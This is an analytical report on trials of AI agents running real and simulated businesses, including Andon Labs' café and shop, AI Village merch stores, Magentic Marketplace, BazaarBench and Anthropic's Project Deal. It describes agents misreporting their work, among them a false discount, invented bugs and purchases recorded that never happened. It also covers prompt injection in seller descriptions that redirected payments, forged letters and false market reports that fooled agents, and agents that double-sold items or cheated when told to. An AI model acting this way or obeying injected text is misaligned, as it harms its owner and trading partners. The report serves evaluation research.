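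Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June, when a screen on the wall showed that 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had fallen to 18,486 since March 15, a loss of 93.8%. Landymore, citing the Associated Press, gives the starting budget as $21,000, and neither article explains the difference. If the $13,000 deposit came out of this money, it accounts for about half the loss, and the owner may eventually get it back.

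By then Andon Labs had moved Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the two models. A barista found the new version much more attentive. It counted stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't bought cinnamon buns. But Mona hadn't ordered any buns that day, and most of the menu was unavailable. The comparison is poor because GPT-5.5 took over a café that had almost run out of money.

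The café had lost another 715 kronor by lunchtime on the day of the visit. Losing 715 kronor a day, it would have run out of money in 26 days. But it was still running in November, so Andon Labs had probably added money. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days the model fees matched or exceeded the takings, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Even at an assumed $10 each, ten sales would bring in $100, compared with about $330 a day in the first two weeks.

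### Losses that nobody asked for

Mona bought the eggs and Luna bought the candles without any customer persuading them, which shows that an agent can waste its owner's money even when nobody pressures it. In the formula P = M − C − Y, these orders belong to C, the loss from inability. A prompt telling Mona to be firmer with customers would not have prevented the egg order.

The causes differ even within C. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona forgets an old order once it drops out of the agent's context window. That would explain why Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. It doesn't explain the eggs, because records of past orders wouldn't have shown that the kitchen had no stove. Better records would help with the repeated ordering, but to prevent the egg mistake, somebody would need to describe the kitchen to Mona.

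The famous odd orders also explain little of the café's loss. The ten orders wasted $106 in delivery fees, about 0.4% of what the café had lost by June. Most of the money probably went on setting up, rent and wages, and the café had too few customers to cover them. Andon Market also had few customers and sold fewer than seven items a day. The SFGATE reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found it empty on a sunny afternoon and compared the stock to joke Christmas gifts. A good human manager might have lost money in either place, so M, the profit a competent and loyal shopkeeper would have made, may well have been negative. But Luna chose the shop's stock, so it is partly responsible for the lack of customers there.

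Yielding caused some loss (Y). Luna gave away a sweatshirt for the promise of a video, and was slow to deal with an employee who kept turning up late. These concessions look small next to the other losses, though neither shop has published a count of its concessions.

A test at Fortune shortly before June 2026 separated the two kinds of failure more clearly. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a conference while about 25 editors and reporters tried to break it. They asked for firearms and marijuana, and one forged a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior colleagues, a trick much like the one that fooled the Journal's agents. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused all of it. But it nearly failed at the job itself. It lost track of several ordinary orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then rushed to order everything the night before.

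### Four T-shirt shops

The best independent trial came from AI Digest, which runs the AI Village, a project where several agents work on shared goals while the public watches. In summer 2025, AI Digest told four agents to open online merchandise stores and compete for the most profit over about three weeks. The agents mostly used Printful, which prints an item only after somebody orders it, so they didn't have to buy stock in advance. AI Digest checked the Printful accounts at the end and announced the results in *Holiday* (2025).

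| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 34% |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | 21% |

All four made money, including the same Claude model that had lost money in Anthropic's lunchroom. The profit figures come from the Printful accounts, so they probably leave out model fees. The design removed the easiest ways to lose money. The agents bought no stock, so a bad product cost nothing, and Printful's website wouldn't accept a price below its own cost. When Gemini tried to set one, it mistook the rejection for a broken button.

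The agents were poor at keeping track of their own shops. o3 believed it had sold nothing when it had eight orders. Most of the T-shirts came in only one size because the agents hadn't clicked the buttons for the others, and one customer got an extra-small shirt that didn't fit.

They also believed nearly anything viewers told them. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, an AI-written summary that gets some sales figures wrong, describes viewers inventing market reports about a boom in squirrel merchandise and government subsidies for Japanese bears. Gemini dropped its own design and drew a bear. Like the forged board papers in the newsroom, the reports gave the agent false beliefs, though here the viewers gained only amusement. The organisers then closed the chat to humans for most of the contest. Opus made a false claim of its own, advertising a "mystery discount" of 38.5% that o3 tested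 and found didn't exist.

In *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro attributes its poor result to a series of software bugs. The human editors explain in notes that most of the bugs were its own misclicks, and that its shop had been open for 13 days when it claimed to have been shut out. Luna's post about Andon Market has no such notes, so there is good reason to be careful with it.

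### One company behind most of the shops

Apart from the AI Village, nearly all this field evidence comes from Andon Labs, which built or runs the other shops. Slashdot reports that in September 2026 the company began offering Pion, an agent meant to run any company autonomously, as a research preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs now has a commercial reason to make such agents look capable, though as a safety company it also benefits when they look dangerous. Barmann calls Andon Market a marketing tool.

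The company's public claims can be more optimistic than its results. In June 2026 Petersson told Fortune's conference that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker, though he conceded that the café and the shop were messier than a vending machine. That same month the café's screen showed that nearly all of its money was gone, and in August humans prompted, reviewed and carried out Luna's first dismissal.

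Still, Andon Labs has been unusually open about failure. Andon Market displays its finances on a screen in the shop, and the company's website lists the balance, the models and the prompts. Reporters have also seen the empty shop and the missing buns for themselves. But they can't check the message logs, and Andon Labs chooses which parts to publish.

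## Magentic Marketplace: buying agents in a simulated market

In the shop trials, the agent was the seller, and the owner's main risk was that it would give too much away. An agent that buys for its owner can fail in other ways, such as paying too much or buying the wrong thing. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in October 2025, tests buying agents in an entirely simulated market. Because the program contains every menu and price, Bansal and colleagues could calculate the best purchase available to each customer. That best result is M in the formula P = M − C − Y. Researchers can only estimate M for a real shop.

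### How the market works

A buying agent acts for each customer and a selling agent for each business. They deal with each other through a central program that allows five actions. A buying agent can search for businesses, which gives it only their names and descriptions. It can send messages to ask what is on the menu or whether there is parking. The selling agent can answer and propose an order with items, quantities and prices. The buying agent can then pay for a specific proposal. The fifth action, receive, fetches any new messages. Businesses can't search for customers, so they must wait for a buying agent to message them.

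The customers want either a Mexican meal or work from a home contractor. Each asks for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or a crew that has passed background checks. Bansal and colleagues generated all this data, partly with language models. Their larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and they ran each experiment five times.

Magentic Marketplace created 300 businesses for 100 customers, or three per customer. The businesses created for a customer all sold everything on that customer's list, at randomly drawn prices, but only some offered the extras the customer wanted. No customer's order was contained in anyone else's, so a restaurant built for one customer would not satisfy another.

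### What a purchase is worth

The simulation scores each purchase with a formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and extra the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. Bansal and colleagues chose that multiple so that a customer who pays the average price gains as much as the business takes in. *Consumer welfare* is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

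One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose flautas cost $10.99 on average, so that the meal is worth $21.98 to this customer. If the agent finds a restaurant with both extras that charges $10.49, the utility is

$21.98 × 1 − $10.49 = $11.49

If it instead buys an $8.99 plate at a restaurant without live music, the utility is

$21.98 × 0 − $8.99 = −$8.99

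The agent saved $1.50 on the price but left its owner $20.48 worse off overall. This scoring is harsher than real life, where most people would get some pleasure from cheap flautas without music. The welfare figures therefore mostly measure whether agents check the requirements, since overlooking the music loses the customer $21.98 in value, while paying 10% too much for this meal costs $1.10.

The buying agent's instructions are to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price, and they include the average price of the items. The agent running Anthropic's first office shop received far less guidance.

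### Agents against simple rules

The first experiment compared the agents with three simple rules for choosing a business. One rule picks at random among the businesses that sell the right items. Another picks the cheapest of those businesses without checking the extras. The last picks at random among businesses with the right items and extras, ignoring price. The best possible result comes from always choosing the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

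The agents worked with two kinds of search. With ordinary search, the agent wrote its own query, and the program returned pages of ten results matched to the query by menu items. With perfect search, the program gave the agent the three best-matching businesses, so the agent only had to ask questions and choose.

Under ordinary search, the commercial models beat both rules that ignore the extras. That is a fairly low bar. If a buyer pays the average price A and a fraction p of its purchases fit, its average utility is

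2A × p − A = A × (2p − 1)

which is zero when half the purchases fit and negative below that. A rule that never asks about live music will often buy the wrong meal, so an agent can beat it just by asking.

The results are more impressive under perfect search. Bansal and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result and beat the rule that picks at random among fully suitable businesses, so they must have considered price as well as the requirements. On Microsoft's blog, Bansal and colleagues instead list GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet as the models that came close to the optimum, so only GPT-4.1 is on both lists.

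The open models' results varied more. GPT-OSS-20b, a small OpenAI model, did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b did badly under both kinds of search. In some runs it stopped before paying, and in others it bought from one business after another with no apparent criteria. It also generated criticism of its own wrong actions while carrying them out.

The experiment did not compare the agents with people doing the same shopping. A person who phoned three restaurants would probably also get close to the best result, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can save their owners the phone calls than that they find better deals.

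### Longer lists, worse purchases

Next the researchers went back to ordinary search and raised the number of results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell for every model. The table gives approximate welfare totals for the restaurant market, where the best possible total was about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | 8% |
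| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | 21% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 65.4% |

The totals come from Microsoft's blog, and the falls for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 come from the paper, which gives more exact figures. The blog's text gives GPT-5's final total as 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the paper's 44% fall. GPT-4o lost the least, but it also started lowest, and GPT-4.1 was a better buyer than GPT-4o with either list. Bansal and colleagues stress that they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it deliberated little before answering. An owner who let it think for longer might have lost much less.

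The Magentic Marketplace paper calls this finding a paradox of choice, the idea that people choose worse when they have more options. But only about three businesses in the market were built to sell what a given customer wanted, so roughly 97 of the 100 results were restaurants that couldn't fill the order. The experiment shows that the agents were bad at ignoring irrelevant results, but it didn't test how they would choose among 100 restaurants that could all fill the order.

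Contacting more businesses didn't help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, and its welfare still fell by about a fifth. Sonnet 4 sent only 10 to 15, and many went to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that writing to unsuitable businesses fills the agent's context window and brings in bad proposals early, which the agent is inclined to accept.

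An owner can avoid most of this by showing the agent a shorter list, though whoever ranks the list then has a lot of power over what the agent buys. The exact percentages are probably out of date, because newer models are generally better at working through long texts.

### Taking the first proposal

In the best-known result from Magentic Marketplace, the agents nearly always accepted the first proposal they received. In the results on Microsoft's blog, GPT-4o did so in 100% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20b in 80%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and that speed therefore matters more than quality.

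The lowest case in the paper is GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. It took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, which is a ratio of

60 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 4.5

so the advantage was less than half the bottom of the headline range. The exception has tended to disappear in retelling. In a later talk, Bansal and colleagues put the share of first proposals at almost 80 to 100%, and *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) repeats the 10- to 30-fold figure as an established weakness of shopping agents.

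The test also seems to have been small. All the published rates for proposals are multiples of one fifteenth. The data set named in Microsoft's *Getting Started* guide is called "mexican_3_9", which seems to mean three customers and nine businesses, and three customers over five runs would make 15 choices. If that is the data behind the test, GPT-4.1's 60% was nine choices, and its true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 80%. The largest ratio that 15 choices can produce is 14 to 1, so a 30-fold advantage could only come from combining several tests. The preference for the first proposal is still hardly in doubt, because an agent choosing at random among three proposals would almost never take the first one 14 times out of 15.

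It is unclear whether this preference left customers worse off. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a related test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of the search results, but they don't say whether the businesses in the proposal test were also identical. If they were, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first proposal, and a person would probably have done the same. In that case, the test also could not show that speed matters more than quality, because no later proposal would have been better.

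If the proposals did differ, the loss from accepting the first one may still have been small. Suppose three suitable restaurants ask $9.99, $10.49 and $10.99, and their proposals arrive in random order. An agent that always accepts the first pays $10.49 on average, 50 cents more than it had to. The welfare results also suggest that agents weren't simply accepting the first proposal regardless of price. Under perfect search, an agent that did so should have done about as well as a random pick among suitable businesses, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. They may have compared prices by message before any business made a formal proposal.

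The researchers could settle this with a simple experiment in which the worst suitable business always answers first. They would then measure how much welfare falls compared with a random order. Microsoft's later *SocialReasoning-Bench* takes a broader approach, with agents that negotiate purchases and meeting times for a user. Microsoft scores the value the agent secures and, separately, its due diligence, which is how well its process compares with a competent decision-maker's. An agent that accepts the first of three identical offers without looking at the others should score well on value and badly on due diligence.

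Some researchers are already using such tasks for training. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models on the benchmark's marketplace negotiation, among other games. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) turns Magentic Marketplace's restaurant and contractor tasks into a two-party negotiation. Because this version has only one seller, it can't show whether agents still prefer the first proposal they receive.

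### Order in a list and order in time

Newer models have replaced all those that Bansal and colleagues tested, and later studies have found mixed results on how much listing order matters. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to choose among New York hotels and showed each set of hotels in two different orders. Five small open models picked the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 did not choose one position so consistently, though some favored earlier or later listings. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the earlier hotel in 81% of cases, while several Qwen3 models did so in only about 20%.

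*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that its shopping agents were strongly biased towards the first option. *Vertical tacit collusion* cites an older benchmark in which agents made 77% of their purchases from the top half of the displayed products. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that position mattered little to most language models and more to humans. Owners worried about this bias might therefore do no better by shopping themselves.

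These studies show the agent its options together, whereas proposals in Magentic Marketplace arrive one at a time. The difference matters because the stronger models there showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results but still took the first proposal. (The small Qwen3-4B preferred the business listed last, choosing it in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.) Kireyev's results agree with the finding about search results, but they don't show whether a newer agent with one acceptable offer would wait for a second.

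### When several options would do

Magentic Marketplace instructs its agents to find the lowest price, but real owners often don't specify such goals. Kireyev's hotel test gave no instructions about price or quality, so the choices depended on each model's default preferences. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393 choosing from the same hotels. On a three-night trip, that difference would cost the owner $438.

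Kireyev estimated how strongly each model weighed a hotel's review score and the logarithm of its price, and converted the two weights into dollars at a typical rate of $250 a night:

value of one review point = (review weight ÷ price weight) × $250

The weight on the logarithm of price measures how the model responds to a percentage change in price, so multiplying by $250 converts the result to dollars. The estimated value of one more point on a ten-point scale was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, it ranged from $68 to $1,071. In the studies of human travellers that Kireyev cites, it ranged from nothing to about $61.

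The comparison with humans is loose because nobody gave travellers the same task. The dollar values also depend on how the researcher asks. When Kireyev had Phi-4 Mini reason in writing before it answered, its value for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. So the high values may come partly from answering without reasoning first, and an owner can reduce this effect by having the agent reason before it answers. Stating a preference between price and quality would presumably help more.

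Two owners with the same request can get quite different bills because of the models they use. This isn't disloyalty to the owner in the way that an unearned discount is, because the agent has no instruction to break and the hotel hasn't persuaded it of anything.

### Sellers who lie to buying agents

The remaining experiment tested whether dishonest businesses could win customers by changing their own descriptions. Some claimed awards they hadn't won, and some invented reviews and crowds of satisfied customers. Others warned that rival restaurants had food-safety problems. The most aggressive used *prompt injection*, text placed where an agent will read it and written to look like an instruction. One version told buying agents to choose the business, and a stronger one was disguised as an emergency warning about its competitors.

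Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the emergency version worked on Gemini in some restaurant runs. Prompt injection redirected every payment to the dishonest business when the buyer was GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4B. The last two also sent more money to businesses with fake awards and fake reviews. (The blog's text credits the older Sonnet 4 with resisting everything, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.5, as the paper does.)

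The dishonest sellers had only one chance to fool a buying agent, because the researchers wrote the sellers' descriptions in advance. That may be why Sonnet 4.5 did much better here than against the Wall Street Journal's persistent journalists. Resistance to a fixed text is still useful, because a seller can show the same text to thousands of agents at no extra cost.

Ordinary marketing still influences newer agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures each marketing cue by the extra price it can offset. For example, if an agent is as likely to buy an item at $22 with a certain label as at $20 without it, the label is worth $2 to the seller. The agents responded to some cues and not others, and their pattern of responses differed from people's, so an owner who would ignore a label can't assume that the agent will too.

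Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' lost welfare to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. The design makes this finding nearly inevitable, because the buying agents earn no commission and their instructions mention only the customer's interests. A real shopping assistant might come from a company that sells advertising or takes a share of each sale, and the simulation doesn't test how such an assistant would treat its user.

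"Mistake" is a fair word when an agent struggles to choose from a long list of restaurants, and the resulting loss is C in the formula, the loss from inability. The word fits the prompt injections less well. An agent that sends all its payments to the business that told it to is following a seller's wishes, so at least part of that loss is Y, the loss from yielding, even if the agent believed the instruction was genuine.

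### A second-hand market run by agents

A year later, *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave the selling agents more room to misbehave. It simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents that could each buy and sell, with items and prices from a public sample of eBay listings. The researchers ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, then made copies of each. In each copy, one of five models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, controlled the same 20 agents for another week.

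The ordinary instructions told the agents to list only what they owned, describe its condition truthfully and keep personal information private. Agents running on all five models still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In one case, a GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to two people. The 300 agents made 71 such attempts over the week, and 107 when Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines. This was partly because the platform didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. A real site could prevent many double promises by reserving items automatically.

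Other failures could hurt the agent's own user. Agents tried to confirm deals before the goods had arrived or before anyone had inspected them, which can leave a buyer with nothing. They also made about 1,000 attempts to share personal details or move the conversation or payment off the platform, although they had been explicitly instructed to keep personal information private. Some of these attempts were minor, since the count includes photos that an agent sent without choosing the privacy setting.

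In another condition, Wang and colleagues told the agents to make money dishonestly, for instance by selling items they didn't have or overstating an item's condition. Among all deals in which the tested agents were sellers, the share that went through with an unavailable item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. It rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was also the model that never accepted collusion in Andon Labs' vending simulation.

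GPT-5.4 was arguably more faithful to its owner here, since it did what the owner asked and cheated only strangers. An honest user would still prefer GPT-5.5, because the other people in a deal also have agents, and some of those agents will have dishonest owners.

Cheating seemed to raise average earnings, from $20 a week per agent under ordinary instructions to $33 under dishonest ones, mostly through sales of things the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that any buyer who inspected a bad or missing item would refuse it. Average earnings came to $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with dishonest ones, so the gain from cheating shrank from about $13 to 53 cents. This assumption is optimistic, because a quick look at a used phone doesn't reveal every fault. But the result suggests that a market can protect buyers with little effort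 by having their agents inspect items before they confirm, whether or not the sellers' agents are honest. Magentic Marketplace couldn't have shown this, because its transactions end with the payment.

### Sellers who change their prices

The businesses in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from one sale to the next, which Bansal and colleagues name as a limit of their experiments. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, studied what happens when sellers can respond. They simulated a car-rental market in which each contract has a daily rate of around $70 and two avoidable charges. One is an extra of up to $12, which the renter can avoid by cancelling it online before a deadline. The other is a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter can avoid, by filling the tank.

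Half of the 200 simulated renters got an assistant. Renters without one cancelled the unwanted extra in time on 36% of rentals, compared with 97% when the assistant could cancel it for them. An assistant that could only give advice raised the rate almost as much, to 93%, so a cautious owner could keep the final decision to cancel and lose very little.

Huang and Xiao ran each market twice from the same starting point, once with the sellers' terms frozen and once with the sellers free to change them. With frozen terms, renters with an assistant that could act for them saved $13.70 a day. When sellers could adapt, the saving was $8.70. The sellers had cut their fees but raised the daily rate, and so took back

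($13.70 − $8.70) ÷ $13.70 ≈ 36%

of what the assistants had saved. A simulation with fixed sellers would have overstated the benefit of these assistants by more than half. Economic theory suggests that people without assistants might end up paying for everyone else's savings, but their spending rose by only about 40 cents a day, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

The dollar amounts depend on simulated people who behaved oddly. They opened the fine print on 82.5% of days, while studies of real shoppers found a rate of 1% or less. Many of those without an assistant also failed to book a car and had to take expensive taxis. Preventing this accounts for $3.70 of the $8.70, but real travellers who need a car are probably better at remembering to rent one. The direction of the sellers' response is more believable than its size, because it depends only on sellers wanting to recover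 their lost fees.

Sellers could also defeat the assistants without deceiving them, by accepting cancellations only by phone. When they did, renters with assistants cancelled in time on at most 13% of rentals. Loyalty and resistance to manipulation didn't help, because the assistants couldn't make phone calls.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) concludes more generally, from a simulated market with two sellers, that an agent may choose correctly from the offers in front of it and still give sellers a reason to make worse offers. The habit of taking the first proposal could have this effect. It costs the customer nothing while the proposals are identical, but once sellers notice it, the fastest seller can raise its price.

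## Project Deal: agents trade colleagues' real belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a one-week market in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office without asking the owners to approve any deal. Unlike the customers in Magentic Marketplace, who were entries in a data set, these employees could say whether they liked what their agents had bought. Anthropic published the results in April 2026.

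### From interview to market

In interviews lasting less than ten minutes each, participants told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they had in mind, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents' system prompts were based on these interviews. Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus whatever their agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent.

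The market ran on Slack. A program picked agents at random, and each agent it picked could post an item, make an offer on somebody else's item, or close a deal. Bargaining had no fixed procedure, so the agents haggled in ordinary language. They ran with no human sign-off, though Anthropic notes that it doesn't think people should use agents this way.

The four parallel markets had the same people, belongings and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants could watch two of the markets on Slack, but they didn't know how the markets differed or which one would count. They found out only after a survey about the results of all four, and then met to hand over their goods.

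The market that counted was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, totaling just over $4,000, or about $22 a deal.

Because models were assigned at random, this is the best evidence so far on what a better model is worth to an owner. The office shop's upgrades had all come at once, so the model's effect couldn't be separated from that of the other changes. Here, the people with Opus weren't systematically shrewder or better supplied with things to sell than the people with Haiku. Some people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model.

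But everyone had Opus in the market that counted, so no participant actually lost money by having the weaker agent.

### What the stronger model was worth

The table gives Anthropic's main estimates. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The last column gives a rough 95% range calculated from each estimate and its p-value.

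| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Price received for the same item, as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 | $0.26 to $5.10 |
| Price paid for the same item, as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 | $0.48 to $4.42 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 | −0.27 to 0.70 |

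The mean price across the four markets was $20.05, so an Opus seller got about 13% more and an Opus buyer paid about 12% less. The ranges are wide, though, and the true advantage for a seller could be anywhere from about 25 cents to about $5. The gap in the chance of a sale just misses significance, but that doesn't mean it is zero. Only about one item in three sold, so an extra seven percentage points would matter to someone trying to get rid of a lot of things.

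The best-known example is a folding bicycle, about ten years old, that needed repairs. An Opus agent offered it at around $75. The buyer's agent, also on Opus, offered $55 in the voice of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, because its owner had asked for that. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference:

($75 + $55) ÷ 2 = $65

Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38, which was $27 less than Opus got. Opus sellers also got more on average, but their average advantage was only about a tenth of that gap.

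A lab-grown ruby shows more clearly where such gaps come from. Opus asked $60 for it, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. So $20 of the $30 gap existed before any buyer replied. Haiku's low asking price looks like inability (C in the profit formula), and only the $5 it then conceded looks like yielding (Y).

Anthropic also compared prices for the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average (p = 0.011), or about $160 in total. If the ruby was one of these items, it accounts for nearly a fifth of that total. A few expensive objects can therefore move these averages a lot.

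Random assignment also has a limit here, because it determined which model each owner got, but the agents chose their own trades. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its price advantage came from searching rather than haggling. Anthropic acknowledges that this could overstate the effect. The distinction matters to anyone using the result to judge how well the models bargain, though it matters little to an owner, who gets the extra money either way.

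The same problem is worse in another published comparison. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 gap that Anthropic estimates for the same item, probably because the two groups bought different goods.

### One owner's bargain is another's bad deal

When an agent gets its owner a better price, the person on the other side does worse by the same amount. Suppose the bicycle's owner would accept anything above $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80 (both limits are invented). A sale at any price in between creates $50 of value, and the choice of agent changes only how the two people split it. At $65, the seller gets $35 and the buyer $15, while at $38, the seller gets $8 and the buyer $42.

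So the price advantage disappears when everyone has it. Replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a trade changes the expected price by

$2.68 − $2.45 = $0.23

which is close to nothing. Each owner still has a reason to pay for the stronger model, since being the only one without it is expensive. A whole office that upgraded might get roughly the old prices and a larger bill for model fees.

The extra deals could be a real gain, because a trade that would not otherwise have happened can benefit both sides. They could also be trades that Opus agents won at the expense of Haiku agents who wanted the same goods. The number of deals in each market helps to tell these apart. If Opus users complete 2.07 more deals through new trade alone, then replacing the Haiku agents in a mixed market, about half of the 69, should add roughly

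34.5 × 2.07 ÷ 2 ≈ 36 deals

(The division by two is there because every deal involves two people.) But the market that counted, with Opus throughout, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. One market's total is noisy, but it suggests that Opus users mostly took trades from their colleagues. If so, the 2.07 measures an advantage over neighbours with a weaker agent and is little guide to what better agents would do for a market as a whole.

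### Whether the owners noticed

Anthropic describes the inequality as imperceptible to the participants. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents.

Those averages are weaker evidence than they look. If the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, a deal that was bad for a Haiku buyer might score 3 and one that was bad for a Haiku seller might score 5, and the two would average a fair 4. A worse deal can also be fair. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle has little reason to feel cheated, even if another agent could have got $65.

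Participants also ranked the four bundles of things that their agents had bought and sold. This was a better test because they could compare the results directly, and they had reason to take all four seriously because they didn't yet know which was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three (p = 0.345).

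With only 28 people, though, the test could easily have missed a real preference. At least 20 of them would have had to choose the same way for the result to be significant. If two thirds of all owners preferred the bundle that Opus got them, a sample of 28 would reach that threshold only about 38% of the time. The actual result, 61% for Opus, is compatible with a true share from about 41% to 78%. Estimating the share to within five points would take nearly 400 people, and only 61 of the 69 participants started the survey.

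The satisfaction ratings are also inconclusive. They were slightly higher for Opus, and the range in the table allows for an advantage of up to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Owners may have noticed a fair amount of difference or none at all.

Ranking a bundle is also different from spotting a bad price. On average, a person bought and sold just under three items in each market, so Haiku's worse prices would have cost about

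2.8 × ($2.68 + $2.45) ≈ $14

spread over five or six deals. An observant owner might see that and still prefer the Haiku bundle because it included a book they had wanted for years. To find out whether owners can recognise a weaker agent, researchers could ask them to guess which of two markets had given them one, and pay them for a correct answer.

These participants saw what four sets of agents had done with the same belongings. Owners outside an experiment would see only one result, so they would have even less chance of noticing that they had lost out. Anthropic's worry that people could be losing out without realising is therefore reasonable, though this survey can't establish that it is happening.

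### Whether it helps to ask for a hard bargain

Some participants told Claude to negotiate hard and start with very low offers, while others wanted their agents to be pleasant. Claude read the interviews and marked which owners had asked for aggressive negotiation. Anthropic found no significant effect of these requests on the chance of selling an item (p = 0.43) or on the price buyers paid (p = 0.778).

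Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to around $1 and was no longer significant. The adjustment is sensible if these people simply had more valuable things to sell. But an asking price is also an instruction to the agent, so if a tough negotiator names a high price and the agent sticks to it, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

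Owners also chose their own instructions, whereas models were assigned at random, so other differences between owners could have affected this comparison. The estimate is imprecise too. By the same rough method as in the table, aggressive buyers could have paid anywhere from $3.30 less to $4.50 more than other buyers, and a saving of $3.30 would be larger than the $2.45 that buyers gained from having Opus. Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions is therefore plausible but not well established by this experiment alone.

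Earlier simulations also found that stronger models generally get better deals, whether buying or selling. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled with one another over cars, electronics and homes. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew only the retail price and its own budget. Among models of the same family, larger ones did better than smaller ones.

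To measure the difference in money, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weak sellers took in 9.5% less on average, and weak buyers paid roughly 2% more. The 9.5% is a drop in payments, though they call it a loss of profit. If an item cost the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, a 9.5% lower price would cut the $20 profit by $9.50, or nearly half. The calculation covers only 39 products, with an average payment of around $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates it.

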